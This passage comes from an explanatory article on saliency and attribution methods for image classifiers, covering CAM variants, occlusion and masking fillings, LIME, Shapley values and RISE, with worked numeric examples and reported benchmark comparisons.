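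Most networks of the time did not end this way. Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers of several networks with a convolutional layer, global average pooling and one fully connected layer, then trained the networks further. This usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues tested localisation by drawing a box around the largest connected patch with values above 20% of the map's maximum. On the original GoogLeNet, which has a 7-by-7 grid, CAM had an error of 49.3%, barely better than the 50.6% for gradient maps. On the modified GoogLeNet, which has a 14-by-14 grid, CAM's error was 43.0%. With a hand-tuned rule for choosing boxes, its error on the ImageNet challenge's test set was 37.1%, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps. Much of CAM's advantage in that comparison therefore came from changes to the network, and Zhou and colleagues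 think the finer grid was important.

### Grad-CAM: gradients in place of weights

A network with several fully connected layers has no single weight w_k between a feature map and a class. Selvaraju and colleagues' method, Grad-CAM, uses the average gradient instead:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A_k(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

This needs no changes to the network and no retraining, only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

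Wherever CAM applies, the two methods agree up to a constant factor. With global average pooling, raising one activation in map k by 1 raises the map's average by 1/Z and the class score by w_k/Z. The gradient is therefore w_k/Z at every position, and so is its average. Before the final rectifier, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by Z. In the example, Z is 4, so the weights are 0.125 and −0.25 and the map is [[0.5, 0], [0, −0.5]]. Software usually rescales maps to the range 0 to 1 before displaying them, which removes the constant factor.

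The rectifier then sets the negative value to zero, so in the units of the CAM map, [[2, 0], [0, −2]] becomes [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. The map now shows strong evidence for the class in the top left, but not the equally strong evidence against it in the bottom right that cancels it out. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and they found that localisation was worse without the rectifier. Discarding them makes sense for finding an object, but it hides the reason for a low score. Reversing the sign of the gradients recovers the discarded evidence as [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation because it marks regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class.

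Brightness also can't be compared between photographs after rescaling, because the highest value in every map becomes 1, whether the evidence there is strong or weak.

### A coarse grid under a smooth picture

A 7-by-7 grid over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has cells 32 pixels wide, so each number in the map covers 1,024 pixels. If a bird's eye and beak fall in the same cell, the map can't show which of them mattered.

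The enlarged map usually looks like a smooth blob because the software interpolates between cell centres. If neighbouring cells have the values 1 and 0, the map fades evenly from one to the other over 32 pixels, although the method calculated only those two values. *F-CAM* (2021) points out that interpolation doesn't take into account an object's colour and texture, so the blob's boundary needn't follow the object's. A blob that seems to fit a dog's head neatly may do so largely by chance.

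Selvaraju and colleagues add detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, can show a tiger cat's stripes. But Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation hardly depends on the class, so seeing the stripes in the map is not evidence that the network used them to choose that label.

### Credit for places the network ignored

Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for all positions. This is exact when the network applies global average pooling to the maps, but a network that feeds them directly into a fully connected layer can weight each position differently. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that in such a network, averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM highlight regions the network did not use.

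If a network has a single feature map [[4, 0], [0, 2]] and a fully connected layer with weights [[2, 0], [0, 0]], the class score is 8, and all of it comes from the top left. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by the average weight, 0.5, which gives [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. The bottom right gets half as much importance as the top left, although the weight at the bottom right is zero.

Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

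H(i, j) = Σ_k ∂S/∂A_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j)

This is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. In the example it gives [[8, 0], [0, 0]]. For a CNN that ends in one fully connected layer, these values are exactly the terms the network adds, along with a constant, to get the class score. With more fully connected layers, this is no longer guaranteed. With global average pooling, as in ResNet and DenseNet, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer, so the problem doesn't arise there.

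Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, in which objects are outlined, using networks without global pooling. Forty-two crowd workers judged 250 pairs of maps, and in 16 of the 20 classes they more often picked the Grad-CAM highlight as the larger one. Grad-CAM also scored slightly better on localisation, with an object overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other. However, it described the network's calculation less accurately.

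Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on a VGG-style network whose last feature maps had 14 rows. They permanently set the weights from the bottom nine rows to zero, so the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, but Grad-CAM marked parts of the unused strip. They also prove that for a simple untrained network that has more than 20 filters and does not use half the image, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black. Of the six CAM variants they describe, all except HiResCAM give each feature map a single weight.

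Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps get steadily worse towards the input, because early units cover only small areas of the image and respond to less meaningful features. Averaging probably adds to the problem, since the same edge can support a class in one part of the image and count against it in another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, says that users have to choose the layer carefully to locate clinically relevant regions, and warns that Grad-CAM may highlight background or imaging artefacts. Such a map may be faulty, or it may accurately show that the network relies on artefacts.

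### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed Grad-CAM++ for photographs with several objects of the same class, where Grad-CAM often marks only one. In their example, three 80-cell feature maps each detect part of the object, in 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively. The gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM weights the maps by 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller parts appear fainter. Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive gradients and multiplies each by its own coefficient. Ideally, these coefficients would give all three maps the same weight.

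The coefficient in most implementations simplifies to

1 / (2 + g · ΣA)

where g is the gradient at that cell and ΣA is the sum of the feature map. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that the second term is usually tiny, so the coefficient is close to 1/2 almost everywhere. With a constant 1/2, the three maps would have weights of 7.5, 2 and 1, the same proportions as in Grad-CAM. When the denominator happens to approach zero, the coefficient explodes. Over 10,000 images, it ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation, and they attribute the method's good results to its use of positive gradients alone.

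Grad-CAM++ takes almost no more computation than Grad-CAM, but it isn't always better. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares the two methods on 200 images of hand signs. Grad-CAM++ gave compact maps that fitted the fingers closely, while Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Yet Grad-CAM scored better on both deletion (0.081 against 0.110, lower is better) and insertion (0.888 against 0.774, higher is better).

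Score-CAM avoids gradients altogether. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Score-CAM* that a large average gradient doesn't guarantee a large effect. In one of their examples, the feature map with the highest weight of three raised the class's output least when they kept only the region it highlighted. Their method calculates the weights in four steps:

1. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
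2. Multiply the photograph by this mask.
3. Run the masked photograph through the network and subtract the baseline's class score.
4. Put the results for all feature maps through a softmax, so that the weights add up to 1.

The softmax makes every weight positive. If one feature map's mask raises the class score by 2 and another's lowers it by 1, their weights are about 0.95 and 0.05. The second map still adds a little importance to its region, even though its mask lowered the score.

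Wang and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping the half of each image that the map ranked highest. The network's output for the class fell by 31.5% on average with Score-CAM, 45.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The test favors Score-CAM because it resembles the way Score-CAM chooses its weights.

Score-CAM's main drawback is its slowness, because a layer with 512 feature maps needs 512 extra forward passes. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) report in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that Score-CAM took 7.5 seconds per image on their system, about eight times as long as Grad-CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) lists successors, such as ReciproCAM and Cluster-CAM, that reduce the computation by grouping feature maps or masking features directly.

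### Getting a finer map

Several methods replace the coarse grid with a full-resolution map. *F-CAM* trains a decoder to enlarge the map, using pixels sampled from the coarse map as examples of object and background. *Poly-CAM* (2022) repeatedly combines the detailed activations of early layers with enlarged maps from later ones, and sets the weights by masking the image, which requires extra forward passes. *FeatUp* (2024) enlarges the features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before computing the map, and needs a separately trained upsampler. These methods can draw cleaner outlines, but a trained decoder or upsampler may add edges from the photograph that the classifier never used.

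SVD-Fusion CAM, by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, gets finer maps without training anything. It arranges a layer's gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each entry with its column's average, while HiResCAM uses the table unchanged. SVD-Fusion CAM applies a singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of patterns, strongest first, and keeps only the first one to three. Each pattern multiplies one weight per cell by one weight per feature map. For a table with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), the first pattern reproduces the table exactly, whereas Grad-CAM's averaging turns both rows into (1, 0.5).

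In real networks, the first pattern contains only 30% to 35% of the gradient's energy. Keeping so few patterns concentrates the map, but the result follows the network's actual gradients less closely than HiResCAM does.

The second part of the method adds a map from an earlier, finer layer. A target that covers a fraction ρ of the image occupies about ρ times the number of cells in a layer's grid. In the study's brain scans, pituitary tumours cover 1.41% of the image on average, which is 0.9 cells of an 8-by-8 grid. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend adding a finer layer when the target occupies fewer than about four cells. For pituitary tumours, adding a 30-by-30 layer raised the share of maps whose strongest point lay on the tumour from 7.3% to 27.7%.

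Tests of the method used 859 brain scans with tumours (BRISC 2025) and 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs. In the table, lift is the share of the map's importance that falls on the target, divided by the share of the image that the target covers. A uniform map has a lift of 1.

| Method | Scans: lift | Scans: strongest point on target | Photographs: lift | Photographs: strongest point on target | Photographs: overlap |
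|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 1.53 | 89.0% | 37.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.76 | 23.6% | 1.40 | 88.2% | 42.8% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 1.63 | 91.4% | 34.8% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 2.31 | 43.3% | 1.71 | 94.7% | 26.1% |

SVD-Fusion CAM located the strongest point most accurately on both datasets and took only 3% longer than Grad-CAM. Its compact maps overlapped poorly with large objects, and Grad-CAM++ had a higher lift than SVD-Fusion CAM for gliomas, one of the three tumour types (1.85 against 1.73).

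The results give little evidence that SVD-Fusion CAM's maps are more faithful than HiResCAM's. On 180 photographs, HiResCAM was slightly better on both deletion (0.341 against 0.349) and insertion (0.854 against 0.848). On 180 scans, SVD-Fusion CAM was slightly better on insertion (0.847 against 0.840), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it was clearly worse on deletion (0.510 against 0.442). Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the deletion result to scans with missing pixels being unlike the training data, but insertion also uses unrealistic images. The researchers also chose SVD-Fusion CAM's layers and number of patterns to maximise localisation on separate images from each dataset, while the competing methods all used the last layer.

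### Does a cell stand for the pixels beneath it?

Enlarging a feature map assumes that each cell describes the patch of the photograph directly beneath it. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this assumption by changing a photograph in small steps, following the gradient, to push one cell's activations towards zero. The cell is most sensitive to the pixels that changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet's 7-by-7 grid depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face.

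These are visual examples, but the partly blind network supports the same conclusion. Only the top five rows of its last feature maps could affect the output. These rows lie over the top 80 rows of pixels but received information from the top 170. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies to cells of the feature map, and a marked cell's activation may still depend on pixels some distance away.

Zhang and Günther turned the test into an importance function, also called FAME. It changes the image in up to 500 steps to lower the class score, then blurs the total change at each pixel to make the map. This avoids enlarging a coarse grid. But FAME measures sensitivity to a deliberate change, not the contribution that CAM measures.

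They compared it with other methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. One test measured overlap with the box around the object. The other removed the highest-ranked 10%, 30% or 50% of pixels and measured how much the network's performance fell, so a higher score is better. The table also includes FullGradCAM, which combines gradients from the image and all the feature maps.

| Method | Overlap | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
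|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.8% | 0.267 | 1.035 | 2.256 |
| HiResCAM | 38.8% | 0.267 | 1.035 | 2.256 |
| FullGradCAM | 48.8% | 0.253 | 1.020 | 2.289 |
| FAME | 46.1% | 0.425 | 1.150 | 2.167 |

FAME was best at finding the few pixels that mattered most, but it scored lowest of these four methods once half the image had been removed. FullGradCAM's maps also overlapped better with the objects than FAME's did. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM scored equally, as one would expect for a network with global average pooling.

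FAME also did well on face recognition in most conditions. But CorrRISE, which hides random patches, had better deletion scores with all three networks on the most distant surveillance images. FAME took 2,116 seconds on 700 pairs of faces, compared with 366 for Grad-CAM and 7,426 for CorrRISE.

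## Importance from hiding parts of the image

Class activation mapping needs access to a network's feature maps, and usually to its gradients. Someone who uses a classifier through an online service gets only its outputs, but can still hide part of an image, run the network again and compare the results. This procedure works for any classifier, so it also allows comparisons between networks of different designs. Many methods that hide parts of the image track the class's probability rather than its score, because a service may return only probabilities.

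### A grey square moved across the image

Zeiler and Fergus described the simplest version, occlusion, in the same paper as DeconvNet. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the network's output for the class, and repeated this with the square in other positions. The importance of a patch is its removal effect, the drop in the class score when the square covers it. If patches overlap, a pixel's importance can be the average importance of the patches that cover it.

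In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest activation responded to the text on the car, but the network's output was most sensitive to covering the wheel.

Occlusion needs one run of the network for each position of the square. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) tested it with a 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-pixel image, this gives (224 − 64)/8 + 1 = 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs. Fleuret's *Visualizing the processing in the input* uses a 32-pixel square and steps of 2 pixels, which would take 97 × 97 = 9,409 runs on an image of the same size.

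The size of the square also changes the result. A small square can give a finer map, but it leaves most of the object visible. A large one can hide a whole head, but then the map can't show whether the eyes or the ears mattered. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) compared several sizes. The researchers were surprised that removing even a single pixel had a measurable effect, but the pattern of positive and negative values was hard to interpret. Squares 10 pixels wide gave a good balance, and very large ones gave blurry maps. Hiding pixels together can have a different effect from hiding them one at a time, so the maps from large squares were not just smoothed copies of those from small squares.

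### What to put in the hole

Covering part of an image with a grey square removes some content and adds the square. Suppose the class score for a dog is 5, and would be 4 if grass replaced one ear. If a grey square over the ear lowers the score to 2, occlusion gives the ear an importance of 3, but 2 of those 3 points come from using a grey square instead of grass.

Networks react to the square as they do to any other pattern. Its borders are sharp and straight, and early filters respond to such edges. Few training photographs contain flat grey squares, so training has done little to make the network ignore them. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a network may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as "balloon". Researchers call this problem missingness bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows partly masked photographs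 that ResNet-50, a CNN, put into plausible but wrong classes.

Other fillings reduce the problem but bring their own.

| Filling | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Black, white or grey | Creates sharp borders, and barely changes a region that already has that colour |
| The region's average colour | Keeps the region's colour and outline |
| Blur | Keeps the coarse colours |
| Random pixel values | Adds noise that photographs rarely contain |
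| Content from a generative model | May redraw the hidden object |

*Hide and Seek* (2026) explains that blurring destroys detail but usually leaves a region's average colour almost intact. According to Petsiuk and colleagues, a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from what remains and the surroundings. Random pixel values are an early alternative to the grey square, which *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) traces to a 2014 paper.

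Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hidden region with content that fits the rest of the image. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) mentions medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. This comparison is useful to doctors because it shows how the lesion affects the classification of an otherwise similar scan.

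But a good inpainting model may redraw what was hidden. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, hid three rose hips and filled the gap with LaMa, a fast inpainting network. LaMa reconstructed all three from a few pixels of fruit left visible at the edge of the mask. When the mask was widened slightly to cover those pixels, LaMa drew background instead. Even when the mask leaves no such pixels visible, an inpainting model may replace a dog's missing ear with another ear, so the score hardly changes even if the network relies heavily on ears.

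With vision transformers, the user can leave out the hidden patches instead of filling them in. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* recommends this and shows examples of images that a transformer still classified correctly with patches missing. However, a transformer trained only on complete images may still react to the missing patches. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes two further remedies, training on masked images and redesigning the network, as impractical for many large pretrained models.

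### Averaging over plausible fillings: prediction difference analysis

Zintgraf and colleagues' method, prediction difference analysis, tries many fillings and averages the results. The class probability without patch w is

p(c | x without w) = Σ_v p(v | surroundings) · p(c | x with v in place of w)

Here v runs over everything that could fill the patch, and each possibility counts in proportion to how well it fits the surroundings. The importance of the patch is its weight of evidence:

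WE_w = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without w), where odds = p/(1 − p)

If hiding a patch lowers the class probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1, so the patch's importance is log₂(9/1), or about 3.2. If hiding it instead raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.95, the odds rise from 9 to 19, and its importance is log₂(9/19), or about −1.1.

There are too many possible fillings to run the network on all of them, so the researchers drew 10 samples for each patch. They compared samples from the same area of other photographs with samples from a simple statistical model that predicts a 10-by-10 patch from the narrow border around it. The model gave maps that concentrated more on the object. Using the model also lowers the importance of anything predictable from the neighbouring pixels, so a patch gets a high value only if it affects the class and is hard to guess.

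In the researchers' main example, GoogLeNet labels a photograph "cockatoo". The bird's face has high positive values, while parts of its body have negative ones. They think the network treats the body as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf". Because the method uses probabilities, evidence for a rival class counts against "cockatoo".

The calculation took about 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG-16. Seo, Oh and Oh (2018) explain in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* that it is slow because taking 10 samples at every pixel of a 256-by-256 image requires about 655,000 runs of the network. They instead divided the image into 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 superpixels and hid each superpixel once, which takes 62 runs and about 5 seconds. They filled the hidden regions with colours typical of the image's border,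 since the border usually shows background.

One photograph shows a Samoyed beside another dog. When the image was divided into 16 superpixels, each dog had its own. Erasing the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, while erasing the other dog or the grass had little effect. The result depended heavily on the number of superpixels. Coarse divisions showed the overall shape of a large violin, but the Samoyed needed at least 8 superpixels. Averaging the five maps avoids having to choose one division.

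### When either of two eyes is enough

Hiding one region at a time fails when the image contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a network outputs 1 for "face" if it detects at least one eye, and 0 otherwise. In a photograph with two eyes, hiding either one leaves the output at 1. Occlusion therefore gives each eye an importance of 0, even though the output depends only on the eyes.

If the network outputs 1 only when both eyes are visible, hiding either eye lowers the output to 0. Occlusion then assigns each eye an importance of 1, so the importances add up to 2 even though the output is 1.

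Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, found this kind of redundancy in a photograph of two zebras. They removed one zebra's head and classified the edited image with five well-known networks. The probability of "zebra" fell by less than 0.01 in four networks and rose slightly in the other. Probabilities close to 1 can hide some changes in the class score, but Gu and Tresp report that using class scores instead did not always solve the problem.

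One proposed alternative is to show the network each region alone instead of hiding it. If either of two regions is enough for the classification and a third is irrelevant, the proposed formula gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But the formula fails when the network needs both regions, such as both eyes. Each region alone then produces an output of 0, and the formula gives 1 to all three, including the irrelevant one. A method has to test combinations of regions to handle both cases.

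### LIME: a linear model of random combinations

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random set of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are visible.

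The linear model is g(z) = w₀ + Σ_j w_j z_j, where z_j is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weight w_j is the superpixel's importance. LIME chooses the weights to minimise

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²)

Here f(z) is the network's output for a copy, and D(z) is the copy's distance from the original, so copies with few hidden superpixels count more. The term Ω keeps the explanation simple, for example by limiting it to 10 superpixels.

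For the two eyes, LIME's values depend on how quickly the weight π falls as more of the image is hidden. If π halves with each hidden eye, LIME gives each eye 1/3 when either eye is enough for the classification and 2/3 when the classification requires both. If π falls faster, copies with both eyes hidden count for less, so the values move towards the 0 and 1 that occlusion gives. If all copies count equally, each eye gets 1/2 in both cases.

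Ribeiro and colleagues name two limitations. First, superpixels can't represent some reasons for a classification. For example, if a network labels every sepia photograph "retro", no particular region is responsible. Second, if the network is strongly nonlinear even near the image, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. Checking how well the linear model fits can help detect this.

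LIME's ranking also depends on the filling. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fillings, including black and several average colours, on a photograph of a band-aid. LIME didn't rank the band-aid first with any of them. They explain that a filling fails if its colour resembles the hidden region or if the superpixel's outline reveals the object. With LaMa's inpainting, LIME ranked the band-aid first. This doesn't prove that the new ranking is right, since the network might rely on something else, but the network's gradient also pointed to the band-aid.

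They then compared three versions on photographs from ImageNet. LIME-G uses an older inpainting model called DeepFill. Realism measures how much the filled images differ from real ones in a classifier's features. A map gets a better crop score if a small rectangle around its top superpixels is enough for the network to recognise the class. The table gives each version's best average crop score among the mask widths they tried.

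| Version | Realism (lower is better) | Crop score (lower is better) | Agreement between runs (1 is perfect) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, average colour | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G, DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.744 | 0.723 | about 9 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | −1.816 | 0.852 | about 12 |

LaMa's images are clearly the most realistic. Its crop score is a modest 0.19 better than LIME's, equivalent to a rectangle about 17% smaller at the same probability, and scores varied far more between the 100 images. LaMa also makes LIME slightly less repeatable, perhaps because the content it generates in one hole depends on which other superpixels are hidden.

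### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weighting rule is a matter of choice. The Shapley value, from game theory, follows from a short list of requirements instead. It treats the regions as players in a team and the class score as the team's winnings. Let v(T) be the score when only the regions in the set T are visible. With n regions, region i gets

φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

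where T runs over all sets that don't contain i. This is the average amount that i adds to the score when the regions appear one by one, taken over all possible orders.

If either eye is enough, the first eye to appear adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each eye comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. If the network needs both eyes, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each eye again gets 1/2. In both cases the values add up to the output, which occlusion's values do not. But because the values are the same in both cases, they don't show whether the eyes are interchangeable or both necessary. Occlusion does distinguish the two cases if we also hide both eyes together.

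Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only values that meet three requirements:

- The values must satisfy completeness, with an empty image as the baseline.
- A missing feature must get zero.
- If the network changes so that a region adds at least as much as before in every combination, its value must not fall.

The proof takes the definition of an empty image as given, so Shapley values still depend on how the hidden parts are filled in. Lundberg and Lee recommend averaging the output over what the hidden part could contain, given the visible part, as prediction difference analysis also does. Most software makes the simpler assumption that the hidden part is independent of the visible part.

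An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of regions. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) divides its images into only 14 segments to keep this feasible, which means 2¹⁴ = 16,384 runs. Fifty superpixels would need about 10¹⁵. Researchers therefore estimate the values, usually in one of two ways. The simpler is to average over a random sample of orders. The other is Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model as LIME does but gives a copy with k of n regions visible the weight

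π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions from n. With four regions, copies with one or three visible regions get a weight of 0.25, and copies with two get 0.125. LIME gives nearly empty copies the least weight, whereas Kernel SHAP gives them as much as nearly complete ones. The formula gives the empty and complete images infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. With every combination included, the fitted weights are exactly the Shapley values. In tests with decision trees, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that regression estimated nonlinear models much more accurately than sampling orders did.

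Recent papers question whether these averages suit images. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that some of the requirements fit image data badly. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) gives examples. In a photograph of a stove, flames raised the "stove" score when little else was visible, but adding them when most of the stove was visible lowered the score from 9.00 to 7.80. The flames' Shapley value, which averages over all contexts, was still 3.60. Similarly, adding a flag to a nearly complete picture lowered the "flagpole" score from 9.87 to 7.05, but the flag's Shapley value was 3.76.

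Nagarajan and colleagues suggest the least core, another method from game theory. It divides the full score so that no group of regions gets much less than the score it would produce alone. The flames then get 0.85 and the flag 1.77. The researchers selected only regions whose effect reversed in this way, 354 for ResNet-50 and 108 for a vision transformer, so their results don't show how common the problem is. They define such a region as one that lowers the class score when added to the rest of the image, which is the same as having a negative occlusion value. Hiding the region once would therefore reveal the problem with far less computation. The Shapley value of the flames is correct as an average, but it is easy to misread as their effect in the complete photograph.

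### RISE: averaging random masks

LIME and most Shapley estimates for images need fixed regions. Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), uses random masks instead. Each mask starts as a 7-by-7 grid in which every cell is 1 or 0 with equal probability. RISE enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, smooths the transitions and shifts it by a random amount. It then multiplies the image by the mask, which darkens the hidden parts to black, and runs the network. The importance of pixel i is

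R_i = 1/(N · E[M]) · Σ_k f(x ⊙ M_k) · M_k(i)

where f is the network's output for the class, M_k is the k-th of N masks, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] is the average mask value. With masks of only zeros and ones, R_i is the average output over the masks that leave pixel i visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Coarse grids keep the number of possible masks down and avoid scattered single-pixel changes, which can affect the output unpredictably.

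In one example, ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" marked the one black sheep.

RISE values are hard to interpret on their own. In the example with the two eyes, suppose the network outputs 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 otherwise, and each mask hides each eye independently with probability 1/2. The left eye gets 1, because the output is 1 for every mask that leaves it visible. A background pixel gets 3/4, because three quarters of all masks leave at least one eye visible. Only the difference between the two values is informative.

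| Method | Each eye, if either is enough | Each eye, if the network needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one eye at a time | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, weight halved per hidden eye | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| RISE | 1 | 1/2 |

On ResNet-50, RISE had a better insertion score than LIME or occlusion (0.727 against 0.694 and 0.662).

### Cost, repeatability and the choice of regions

The methods that hide parts of the image need far more computation than a gradient map, and the amount depends on the settings.

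| Method | Typical setting | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels at several scales | 2 to 32 regions, each hidden once | 62 |
| Occlusion | 64-pixel square, steps of 8 | 441 |
| LIME | Default number of copies | 1,000 |
| RISE | 7-by-7 grids | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Shapley values | 100 orders of 64 patches | 6,400 |
| Prediction difference analysis | 10 samples at every pixel | About 655,000 |

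Faster hardware has made many of these figures manageable. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network in 2016, while Lindl and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds for a later Inception network on a modern graphics processor. Using fewer, larger regions also saves time. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) hides whole objects to find which ones affect a model's written answer. It starts by hiding each object once, and cites a 92% correlation between the scores this gives and exact Shapley values.

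Occlusion with a fixed grey square gives the same map every time, while LIME, RISE and sampled Shapley values give a different one each time because they use random combinations of hidden regions. The random error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. For RISE on ResNet-50, the insertion score averaged over a whole dataset changed by only about 0.0006 across three repetitions. Individual maps can vary much more, and Petsiuk and colleagues themselves show some noisy ones.

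For LIME, the choice of regions can matter more than the number of runs. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to classify scanned documents and explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms. They compared regions from two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with boxes around the text and regular grids. Agreement is the correlation between the rankings from repeated runs. Fit is the share of the variation in the network's output that LIME's linear model reproduces.

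| Regions | Agreement between runs | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus a 30-by-10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the good results to regions that match the structure of the page, which may explain the fit. But the most repeatable division was a 4-by-4 grid that ignores the text, and agreement fell steadily as the grids became finer. The number of regions therefore seems to matter more for repeatability than their shape, probably because a linear model with fewer weights needs less data. Even with text boxes, the linear model left more than 40% of the variation unexplained, so a stable ranking can come from a poor approximation of the network.

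The choice of regions can also hide what the network relies on. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier studies showed that networks use these codes as shortcuts. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The researchers think SLIC merges the small code with the background around it. They did not report how often SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed, so the comparison may favour the text boxes.

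## Searching for the smallest region that decides the class

The methods described so far score each pixel or region separately, so they can't show how regions act together. Other methods search for a set of pixels and evaluate the set as a whole. The result is a mask. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) points out that a reader can check the mask by looking at what it deletes and then running the network on what remains.

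### Sufficient and necessary regions

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes two searches. One finds the smallest region that preserves the network's output on its own. The other finds the smallest region whose deletion changes the output. The first region is sufficient for the class. The second is necessary, in the sense that the network can't recognise the class once the whole region has gone. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, score any set S of regions for both properties:

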